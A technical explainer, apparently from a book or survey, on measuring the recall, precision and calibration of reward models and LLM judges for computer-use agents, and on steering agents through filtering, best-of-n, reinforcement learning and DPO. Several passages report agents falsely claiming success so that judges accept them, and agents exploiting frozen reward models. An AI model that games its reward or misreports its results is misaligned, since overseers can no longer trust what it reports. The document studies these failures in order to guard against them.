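A reward model will score thousands of attempts that nobody looks at, so developers first test it on attempts that people have already labelled. They usually report its accuracy, the share of its judgments that match the labels. Accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake the model makes or account for how often the agent in training succeeds, though both strongly affect what the agent learns.

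### Recall, precision and the agent's success rate

Success recall is the share of successful attempts that a judge accepts, and failure recall is the share of failed attempts that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded. Developers care about precision when accepted attempts earn reward or become training data.

If $s$ is the success recall, $f$ the failure recall and $p$ the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds, then

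$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If an agent completes 20 of 100 tasks, a judge with 95% success recall and 75% failure recall accepts 19 of the 20 successes and 20 of the 80 failures, so about half of the 39 attempts it accepts are failures. If the agent completes 60 tasks, the same judge accepts 57 successes and 10 failures, so only 15% of the accepted attempts are failures. The share of failures among accepted attempts is therefore highest early in training and on the hardest tasks, where the agent has the most to learn.

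Published precision figures are hard to compare because precision depends on how often the tested agent succeeds. *CUARewardBench* contains 139 successful and 133 failed desktop attempts, and its best single judge, the open model GLM-4.5V, reached 82.9% precision. It correctly identified 77.0% of the successes and 83.5% of the failures. At those rates, its precision would fall to about 54% for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

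### OSReward's test of 27 judges

*OSReward* has 1,019 labelled attempts on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, by agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. Of these, 440 succeeded and 579 failed. Three annotators labelled each of the original 1,128 attempts and were unanimous on 75% of them. Senior reviewers settled the disputes, and the team discarded 109 attempts with quality problems. The annotators followed an unusually strict rule that a correct answer counts as a failure if the agent didn't find or check it in the environment.

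The team then gave 27 vision-language models the instruction, the text of the agent's actions and reasoning, and the last five screenshots. The table shows four of these judges, along with OS-Shepherd-9B, a reward model the team trained, and Qwen3.5-9B, the general model they started from. The last column applies the formula above to an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. All figures are percentages.

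| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Accuracy, hard subset | Failures among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0 | 96.6 | 79.8 | 57.0 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7 | 98.9 | 59.9 | 39.4 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 68 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 60.2 | 39 |

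Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were within 0.2 points of it, and Opus 4.6 had the best balanced accuracy. Choosing by accuracy would favour Gemini 3 Flash over GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 would produce a training set with a smaller share of failures here, by rejecting more than a quarter of the good attempts. Even with the best judge, a third of the accepted attempts would be failures.

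The hard subset contains 284 attempts, drawn mostly from those that divided the annotators. Every judge's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points on it, to an average of 52%. Since 70% of these attempts failed, a program that always answers "failure" would match Opus 4.8's accuracy of 69.7%. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here, and Opus 4.8 scores 69.7% on it while the program scores 50%. The team chose these attempts for their difficulty and deliberately included more failures, so the drop doesn't predict how a judge will do on ordinary attempts. But it shows that a judge can have high overall accuracy and still judge deceptive cases very poorly, and an agent in training may learn to produce such cases.

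The human labels aren't perfect either. The reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the hard subset and found 18 wrong labels. They didn't re-examine the easier attempts. Differences of a point or less between judges therefore mean little.

### Why judges accept failures

Together, the 27 judges made three times as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections, while the strongest judges made about twice as many. Accepting an incomplete task was every judge's most common mistake and accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

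The team looked for the cause by changing what the judges received. Showing them three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point, and varying the number from one to sixteen made no consistent difference. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of the verdicts.

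The team concludes from this that verdicts depend more on the agent's text than on the screenshots. That is probably right, but the published tests always kept at least one screenshot, so they can't show how much a judge gains from having one. The text helps on balance, because accuracy fell without it. It records what the agent typed and did on screens the judge never sees, but it also contains the agent's own account of how things went. If the coffee-buying agent ends with "I bought only the coffee, as requested", a judge may accept this even though the agent left the filters ticked.

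*AgentRewardBench*, an earlier study of web agents, includes several such cases. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and accepted the attempt. Another agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It only put the right cereal in the basket and reported this accurately, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

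### Repeated verdicts, votes and cost

A judge's individual verdicts can change from run to run even when its overall accuracy is stable. *OSReward* ran the same judges on the same attempts with some randomness in the output, and 6–9% of the verdicts changed while overall accuracy barely moved. The changes cancel out in an average, but in training each attempt is rewarded according to its own verdict. A reinforcement learning run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. At those rates, about 3,000 to 4,600 of them would change if the developers ran the judge again.

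More thinking helped weak judges by up to 2.8 points and the strongest by only 0.4. A majority vote among the top three judges scored about one point higher than the best of them but cost several times as much. The judges tend to fail on the same attempts, so a vote often repeats their mistake. On 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote can't be used to tell which one.

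Voting works better if the judges can withhold a verdict when they disagree. The *CUARewardBench* team took three verdicts from two models, using two prompts, and counted a verdict only if all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the rejected attempts were failures. The version presented at ICML in 2026 revised these figures to 88.0% and 95.3%. The first version's figures imply that the vote left about a third of the attempts without a verdict. The team did not test the method in reinforcement learning and warns that it might discard valuable training examples. That seems likely, since disagreement is probably most common on difficult or unusual attempts.

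A single round of judging all 1,019 *OSReward* attempts cost $45 with GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.8, the paper gives $86 in one place and about $100 in another. The 51,200 verdicts in the example above would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Opus 4.8, and most projects need many such runs.

### OS-Shepherd, a cheaper judge

The *OSReward* team trained OS-Shepherd to lower that cost. They couldn't afford human labels for such a large training set, so they had several strong judges assess each attempt and kept it only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of attempts passed. The resulting dataset has nearly 100,000 examples, each with a verdict and written reasoning, usually from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

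The team first trained Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts. It then looked for attempts that the model judged wrongly in its default answer but correctly in some random samples. Most were false successes. The team used reinforcement learning to train the model further on about 3,000 attempts, mostly of this kind. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for a badly formatted answer.

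The 9B version improved from 76.7% to 86.1% accuracy on the full set and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hard subset. Much of the hard-subset gain came from the model becoming stricter. Its failure recall there rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, while its success recall fell from 97.7% to 66.3%, so balanced accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%. A stricter model is still useful, as the base-rate example shows, but it isn't necessarily better at telling good attempts from bad ones. The team says the reinforcement learning stage changed where the model errs more than how often. The 35B version did slightly better on the hard subset and no better on the full set.

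OS-Shepherd-9B would produce the 51,200 verdicts for about $68. It also catches many more failures than general Qwen judges on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, two existing benchmarks whose tasks it didn't train on. Gemini 3 Flash costs only about 50% more and is slightly more accurate on the full set, so the reasons to choose OS-Shepherd are its results on the hard cases and its open weights. However, a filter based on agreement can't remove mistakes that all the judges share, and the team had already found many of these. *OSReward* also doesn't report any agent trained with OS-Shepherd's scores, so the model's value as a reward is still unproven.

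### When people, written checks and judges disagree

*AgentRewardBench* compares expert labels, judges and written checks (the programs benchmarks use to grade each task) on 1,302 attempts at web tasks. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The written checks reached 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the attempts the experts counted as successful.

In one task, the user asked which national park was closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the program rejected this because it required exactly "Acadia National Park". Here the program was wrong. Such errors can change which agent looks best. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, in percent:

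| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the checks both scored Qwen2.5-VL higher. The judge overestimated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and GPT-4o by 8, so subtracting the same amount from both scores to offset its leniency wouldn't have corrected the order.

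*OSReward* also compares judges with the written checks in existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the checks on nearly 90% of mobile attempts but only about three-quarters of desktop ones. On OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were attempts that the judge accepted and the check rejected. *OSReward* interprets these mostly as leniency by the judge, and they were more common on long attempts, where five screenshots show little of what happened. Some may instead be errors in OSWorld's checks, since the checks in *AgentRewardBench* rejected many valid answers. Someone would have to review the disputed attempts to find out.

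Some results can be checked only by a program because screenshots don't show them. In *CUARewardBench*, an agent correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size, which a program can read from the disk. Other errors in that study came from gaps in the judge's knowledge. An agent asked to enlarge the text magnified the whole screen instead. Ubuntu has separate settings for the two, but the judge did not distinguish them and accepted the result.

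Experts also make mistakes, as the 18 corrected labels in *OSReward* show. Where a program can read the relevant state, it is the most reliable way to check that state, but a rejection based on an answer's wording is worth rechecking. For everything else, a careful human label is the better reference if the annotator saw the whole attempt and gave a reason that others can check.

### Does a better test score produce a better agent?

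All the benchmarks above rest on the assumption that a more accurate reward model will train a better agent. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that fix software bugs. Two reward models seemed equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training with the first steadily improved the agent, but training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed.

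Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one gets the highest score. In reinforcement learning, every score affects the agent, including those of mediocre and failed attempts. Shum and colleagues therefore measured two other properties. The first was the AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second was calibration, which asks whether about 90% of the attempts scored 0.9 really succeed. To measure it, they grouped attempts by score and calculated the expected calibration error:

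$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{success rate}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of attempts in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a group has an average score of 0.9 but only 60% of its attempts succeeded, the gap is 0.3. Compared with the other reward model, the one that trained the agent well had an AUC 0.095 higher and about a third of the calibration error.

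The finished reward model, SWE-RM, also improved training when Shum and colleagues added its score to a reward based on software tests. Agents trained this way solved 54.8% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for agents trained with the test-based reward alone. Agents trained with SWE-RM's score alone improved faster early on but had a weaker final result. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, agents trained with a poorly calibrated reward model completed 15.0% of tasks, compared with 30.0% for agents trained with the test-based reward alone.

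This is direct evidence from agents, but the reward models differed in both AUC and calibration, so it can't show which had more effect. This matters in practice because developers can often fix calibration by rescaling the scores against a few hundred labels, but rescaling can't separate successes from failures that get the same scores.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why even perfect ranking can be insufficient. Suppose a reward model scores every correct coffee order 0.81 and every order with the filters 0.80. It always ranks them correctly, but reinforcement learning adjusts the agent according to how far each attempt's score is from the average, and here the distance is tiny. The relevant quantity is the variance of the reward over the attempts $y$ that the agent $\pi$ is likely to make:

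$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. Because the variance depends on the agent, a reward model that works well for training one agent can work poorly for another.

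They tested this on a chat model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the true reward. They put all the rewards on the same scale, since multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without helping the reward model tell answers apart. A perfectly accurate reward model that they built with very small gaps between its scores improved the chat model more slowly than the less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chat model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

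These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general rule. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. These experiments used chat models and single answers, and nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for agents that take 50 steps. The basic problem does carry over to a lenient judge, though. If a judge accepts all 16 attempts at a task, they get equal rewards, so the agent can't learn from the differences between them.

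### A procedure for accepting a reward model

There is no standard test for a reward model before training, but the evidence supports something like the following.

1. **Developers label a few hundred attempts by the agent they are about to train, on its training tasks.** Annotators judge them before seeing the reward model's verdicts, and programs check the final state where they can. Old attempts by other agents are a poor substitute. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs of that kind but only 59% of pairs from the model it had to teach.

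2. **They calculate success recall and failure recall, with their uncertainty.** With 100 failed attempts and 75% failure recall, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±8 points. They also count attempts that the reward model couldn't score at all. In Shum and colleagues' tests, a model limited to 32,000 tokens of text could read only 12.5% of the attempts.

3. **They set a limit on false successes and work out the failure recall it requires.** Suppose they allow one failure in every five accepted attempts. With 95% success recall and an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the reward model needs 94% failure recall. None of *OSReward*'s 27 judges reached that on the full set. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, 64% is enough. A team with an imperfect judge can therefore start with easier tasks and use written checks for the hard ones.

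4. **They read the accepted failures and try to produce more.** They can add a confident claim of success to the end of a failed attempt and see whether the verdict changes. They should also report results separately for each application and for long attempts. One specialised reward model in *CUARewardBench*, trained on only 43 Chrome tasks, did worse across ten kinds of software than the general model it was built from.

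5. **They score several attempts at the same task, and score each attempt more than once.** The differences between good and bad attempts should be much larger than the differences between repeated scores of one attempt. If the scores are probabilities, the developers also check calibration.

6. **They run a short training trial and grade the resulting agent with something other than the reward model.** The reward model passes if the independent grade rises along with its own score. Since accuracy can decline as the agent's behaviour changes, they repeat the first two steps on fresh attempts during the full run.

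## Steering the agent with the reward model

Developers can use a reward model to discard an agent's bad attempts, to choose among its attempts or next actions, or to retrain the agent by reinforcement learning. These methods are listed roughly from the weakest to the strongest push towards high scores. A stronger push improves the agent more when the reward model is good, but it also makes the agent follow the model's mistakes more closely.

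Suppose the coffee-buying agent reaches the checkout with the filter box still ticked. It goes back to the shop with probability 0.6, unticks the box with probability 0.3 and presses "pay" with probability 0.1. The reward model scores these actions 0, 1 and 2. Paying should have scored −1, and perhaps it scored 2 because it appeared mostly in successful attempts.

The usual measure of how far a method moves the agent is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of its new policy $\pi$ from its starting policy $\pi_0$:

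$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The unit is the nat. An unchanged agent is at 0 nats, and one that always presses "pay" is at $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$ nats.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Slow or irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Recorded attempts and a pass mark | Discarded attempts | Suits slow actions, because old recordings stay useful |
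| Best-of-n | A reliable ranking of whole attempts | n attempts at every task, for as long as the agent is in use | Unsuitable unless developers can reset the environment |
| Choosing among actions | Scores for actions before they happen | Extra model calls at every step | Suits irreversible actions, because rejected ones never happen |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores that stay accurate as behaviour changes | Thousands of fresh attempts | Needs a sandbox, or a method that reuses old attempts |
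| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of attempts at the same task | New pairs as the agent changes | Suits slow actions, because it can train on recordings |

### Filtering attempts for further imitation

In filtering, also known as rejection sampling, developers keep the attempts that score above a threshold and train on them with the imitation loss. With a threshold of 1 at the checkout, an agent that copied the accepted actions exactly would untick the box 75% of the time and pay 25% of the time. Score differences above the threshold have no effect, so the good action and the overrated one become more likely by the same factor. The KL is minus the logarithm of the share accepted, which is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.9$ nats in this case. With a threshold of 2, the agent would train only on the overrated action, which is a mistake.

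The attempts can come from a model other than the agent being trained. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which trains computer-use agents in synthetic environments, collects four attempts by a stronger model at each of 100 tasks. It keeps at most one success per task to balance the data. *OffSeeker* (2026), about a web research agent, also uses other models' attempts. It removes those with tool errors, bad formatting, wrong answers or low overall quality, which leaves 33,000 for the agent to imitate.

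Filtering can also work on single steps, as it did for WebSTAR. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an Alibaba agent for phones, desktops and browsers. A vision-language judge marks the steps that correctly advance the task, the first step of each reconsideration, and the steps that recover from an error, so even failed attempts yield usable training data. Agents trained on these steps did at least as well as agents trained on complete attempts that passed an executable check. Such checks are slow to write, so the team used the judge for imitation learning and saved the checks for reinforcement learning, which needs accurate outcome labels.

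Developers often repeat the cycle, using the improved agent to generate the next attempts. *CUA-Master* (2026), which describes another computer-use agent, starts each round of imitation from the same base model and trains it on all the data collected so far. This keeps the agent from drifting further with each round.

The gain from a round of training varies. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) compares two sizes of a computer-use agent before and after training them to imitate verified long tasks. One of the larger model's scores rose only from 69.1% to 69.6%, while the smaller model had the largest gain on desktop tasks.

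### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n, which Nakano and colleagues used for WebGPT, keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ attempts and doesn't change the agent's weights. If the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, 16 attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time, and a perfect reward model would select a successful one.

A lenient judge does much worse. Suppose it only accepts or rejects each attempt, with the 95% success recall and 75% failure recall of the earlier example, and developers pick at random among the accepted attempts. The pick will be a success only about half the time, however large $n$ is, because extra attempts add accepted failures as well as successes.

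To estimate the KL, let $v$ be the share of the agent's attempts that score below a given one. For a single random attempt, $v$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nv^{n-1}$, which gives

$$\text{KL} \le \int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\ln\left(nv^{n-1}\right)dv = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 0.6 nats for $n = 4$, 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 3.2 for $n = 64$. The proofs in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) imply that the formula is an upper bound on the KL, although people often quote it as the exact value. The true value is lower when the same attempt can come up more than once. At the checkout, the best of 16 samples is "pay" 81% of the time, and the KL is 1.6 nats instead of the formula's 1.8. With 64 samples the formula gives 3.2 nats, but even a policy that always chooses "pay" is only 2.3 nats from the starting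 policy.

A shopping agent can't make repeated attempts at a coffee order in a live shop, just as it can't with the non-refundable flights mentioned earlier. It would have to practise in copies of the shop that developers can reset, or stop each attempt at the checkout and pay only for the best one.

### Choosing the next action

The reward model can also score several proposed actions at each step, as Web-Shepherd and IntentScore do, so that the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. This requires extra model calls but no extra actions. It is the natural method for irreversible actions, provided that the scorer can identify a bad one before the agent takes it.

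The effects of choosing among proposals at each step add up over a long task. The environment's behaviour cancels out of the KL, so the KL of a whole attempt is the sum of the KLs at its steps, averaged over attempts. Choosing among three proposals adds at most $\ln 3 - 2/3 \approx 0.43$ nats per step, or 8.6 nats over 20 steps, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16 complete attempts. The real figure is lower because the proposals are sometimes nearly identical, as they were with IntentScore. Still, a scorer that slightly overrates one kind of action can mislead the agent at each of the 20 steps.

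At the checkout, "pay" appears at least once among three random proposals 27% of the time, and the faulty reward model picks it whenever it does. Some decisions shouldn't depend on a score. Qwen-UI-Agent has an action for asking the user, which it can use to get confirmation before making payments or handling sensitive data.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. To stop it from chasing the score without limit, developers can subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

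$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much each nat costs. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\hat\pi$ into the objective shows why, since the objective becomes $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches only when $\pi = \hat\pi$. For tasks with many steps, the robotics paper $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for each step, with the action's advantage in place of its reward.

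At $\beta = 1$, the three checkout actions have weights of $0.6$, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.1e^2 \approx 0.74$. Dividing by their sum gives "pay" a probability of 34%. At $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent for "pay" is 8 instead of 2, which raises its probability to 95%. The table compares these results with filtering and best-of-16. In the "true reward" row, −1 replaces the mistaken score of 2.

| | Start | Filter at 1 | Best of 16 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
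|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to the shop | 60% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Untick the box | 30% | 75% | 19% | 38% | 5% |
| Pay with the box ticked | 10% | 25% | 81% | 34% | 95% |
| Average learned reward | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| Average true reward | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.63 | 0.04 | −0.89 |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The learned reward rises in every column, so a developer who looked only at that row would choose $\beta = 0.25$, which has the worst true reward. With correct scores, the same setting would have made the agent untick the box 96% of the time. The penalty limits how far the agent moves whether or not the reward is right, so no value of $\beta$ is safe in itself.

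The penalty protects best against mistakes that the starting agent almost never makes. If the starting agent pressed "pay" once in a million times, training with $\beta = 0.25$ would raise that to only about 0.02%. Good demonstrations make such mistakes rare at the start, so they still help after imitation ends.

Nobody can list every possible attempt and calculate $Z$, so developers approach the solution by sampling. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, explain, policy-gradient methods make an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best known of them, also limits each update. With $\rho_t$ for an action's new probability divided by its probability under the previous version of the agent, PPO maximises the average of

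$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_t\right)$$

where clip keeps $\rho_t$ between the two limits. If $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 10% to 12% earns credit, but raising it further earns nothing more in that update.

Clipping can't replace the KL penalty because it compares the agent with its previous version rather than its starting point. Ten updates that each multiply an action's probability by 1.2 could raise it from 10% to 62%. Developers still often train agents without the penalty. The PPO objective in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on ByteDance's computer-use agent, has clipping but no KL term, and *QUEST* (2026), about a research agent, explicitly omits the term. Omitting it is easier to defend when a program checks the result. In QUEST, part of the reward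 depends on a language model's judgement of whether cited pages support the answer, so the agent has more room to move towards answers that the model wrongly rewards.

QUEST uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. If all of them fail, their rewards are equal and the agent again learns nothing. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts at a task 72% of the time, but one that succeeds 20% of the time will do so only 3% of the time. *Agent World Model in the Wild* gives this as its reason for using imitation before reinforcement learning.

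### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the agent on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues class it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. It starts from the solution above, rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(\tau) = \beta \ln\frac{\hat\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + \beta \ln Z$$

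The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. When both attempts are at the same task, $Z$ is the same and cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for the agent itself, where $w$ is the preferred attempt and $l$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(\tau_w)}{\pi_0(\tau_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(\tau_l)}{\pi_0(\tau_l)}\right)$$

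Each logarithm is a sum over the agent's actions in that attempt. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, and training doubles the probability of buying only the £7.20 bag and halves the probability of buying the £6.40 bag with the filters. The gap becomes $0.5\ln 4 \approx 0.69$, and the predicted preference rises to 67%.

DPO needs no new attempts during training, which helps when a single attempt takes a robot several minutes. Amin and colleagues mention a 2024 project that used it to teach robots pick-and-place tasks from people's preferences between the robot model's own attempts. But the derivation assumes that the agent's choices decide the outcome. If a payment fails by chance, the loss still makes the steps before it less probable. DPO also has no separate reward model to score the new behaviour that training produces,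 so somebody has to compare new attempts. Mislabelled pairs affect the agent directly, without a reward model that developers could test first.

### Demonstrations and rewards in Atari and GPT-3

Most current agents are trained first by imitation and then with a learned reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this order on video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained an agent to imitate an expert, then trained it on rewards from a model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips, collecting new comparisons as the agent improved. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them from before reinforcement learning began, and each agent played for 50 million steps.

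The combination beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore a long way before scoring, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than one with all 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. They made little difference in most other games and hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly.

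Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could train a new agent without further labels. They froze the reward model from their best run in each game and trained an agent from scratch on its predicted rewards. These agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continual labelling, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the agents found behaviour that the frozen model scored too highly, so their predicted reward climbed while their true score collapsed. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models.

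The reward model in Christiano and colleagues' Pong test was trained only on clumsy play. Here, the frozen models had learned from an entire successful run, but a new agent still found gaps in what they had learned.

The result probably shows how well continual labelling works under the best conditions, because in most of the experiments the labels came from a program that read the game's true score and so never labelled an exploit as good play. Human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Annotators tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and some agents then got stuck in repetitive, useless behaviour.

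OpenAI applied the same stages in the same order to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It trained the model on demonstrations, collected people's comparisons of the model's outputs and then used reinforcement learning. Some of the prompts came from users of earlier versions that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. Labellers found that the InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3. Writing answers is easier than using a computer because a bad sentence changes nothing outside the text.

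### UI-TARS-2

UI-TARS-2 repeats a cycle of continued pre-training on tutorials, videos and other broad data, then imitation of high-quality attempts, then reinforcement learning. The trained agent produces new attempts, and a filter sends the good ones to the next round of imitation and the rest to pre-training. Annotators also work within the agent's attempts, where at each step they accept an action the current model proposes or replace it with a better one. The data therefore include situations that the agent itself gets into, much as in DAgger.

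The source of the reward depends on the task. For games, scripts read the game state, and for research questions, a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. For general web tasks, which cover 690 sites, UI-TARS-2 scores its own attempts from the text history and the last five screenshots. The team ran reinforcement learning separately for each kind of task, then took a weighted average of the resulting models' parameters to produce a single model.

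| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (%) | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| OSWorld (%) | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| AndroidWorld (%) | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| 15 browser games (human score = 100) | 44.3 | 59.8 |

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives the OSWorld gain as nearly 10.5%, which is relative to the starting score. The absolute gain is 4.5 points, or about 17 more tasks out of 369. This is still notable because most of the web tasks in reinforcement learning took place in a browser, not in desktop or phone software. The comparison understates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because the agent in the "after imitation" column had already learned from attempts by earlier versions trained with reinforcement learning.

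UI-TARS-2 judged 300 attempts that people had labelled. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 83.8, and it accepted failures relatively often. The team found no substantial reward hacking when it inspected the rewards by hand, and it suggests that a false success does limited harm because most steps in the attempt may be right. That may be true of a long search with a small error at the end, but in the coffee order the same reward also reinforces paying with the box ticked. The rise on OSWorld and AndroidWorld is better evidence against reward hacking, since UI-TARS-2 doesn't grade those tests, but it can't rule out hacking on the web tasks where the model graded itself.

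### $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a robot that reuses its attempts

A robot can't easily make tens of thousands of attempts at a task, partly because a person has to clean up after failures such as spilled coffee. Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence therefore designed a method that learns from every recorded attempt, old or new. Their model $\pi^*_{0.6}$ controls two robot arms that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

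People mark each attempt as a success or failure. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failure adds a large penalty. A learned value function predicts the future reward from camera images. In an attempt that will succeed, that reward is minus the number of steps left. An action's advantage is the reward over the next 50 steps plus the change in predicted future reward. If the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 400 to 330 over those 50 steps, the advantage is $-50 - 330 + 400 = 20$, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50.

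Training then adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input and trains the model to imitate the recorded action in both cases. When the robot is in use, the input always includes "Advantage: positive". The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. Filtering would discard the rest, but this method uses it to teach the model what "negative" means.

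The team first pre-trained the value function and the robot model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then trained the model on demonstrations of one task, had the robot attempt the task, and went back to the pre-trained model and trained it again with the new data. On some attempts, an operator took over to correct mistakes, and the team always marked those corrections as positive in training. The gains below are relative to the robot trained only on demonstrations of the task.

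| Task | New data | Change in completed tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts in each of two rounds | Up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 attempts, 287 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Espresso | 414 attempts, 429 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Boxes | 600 episodes and 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Fell after one round, doubled after two |

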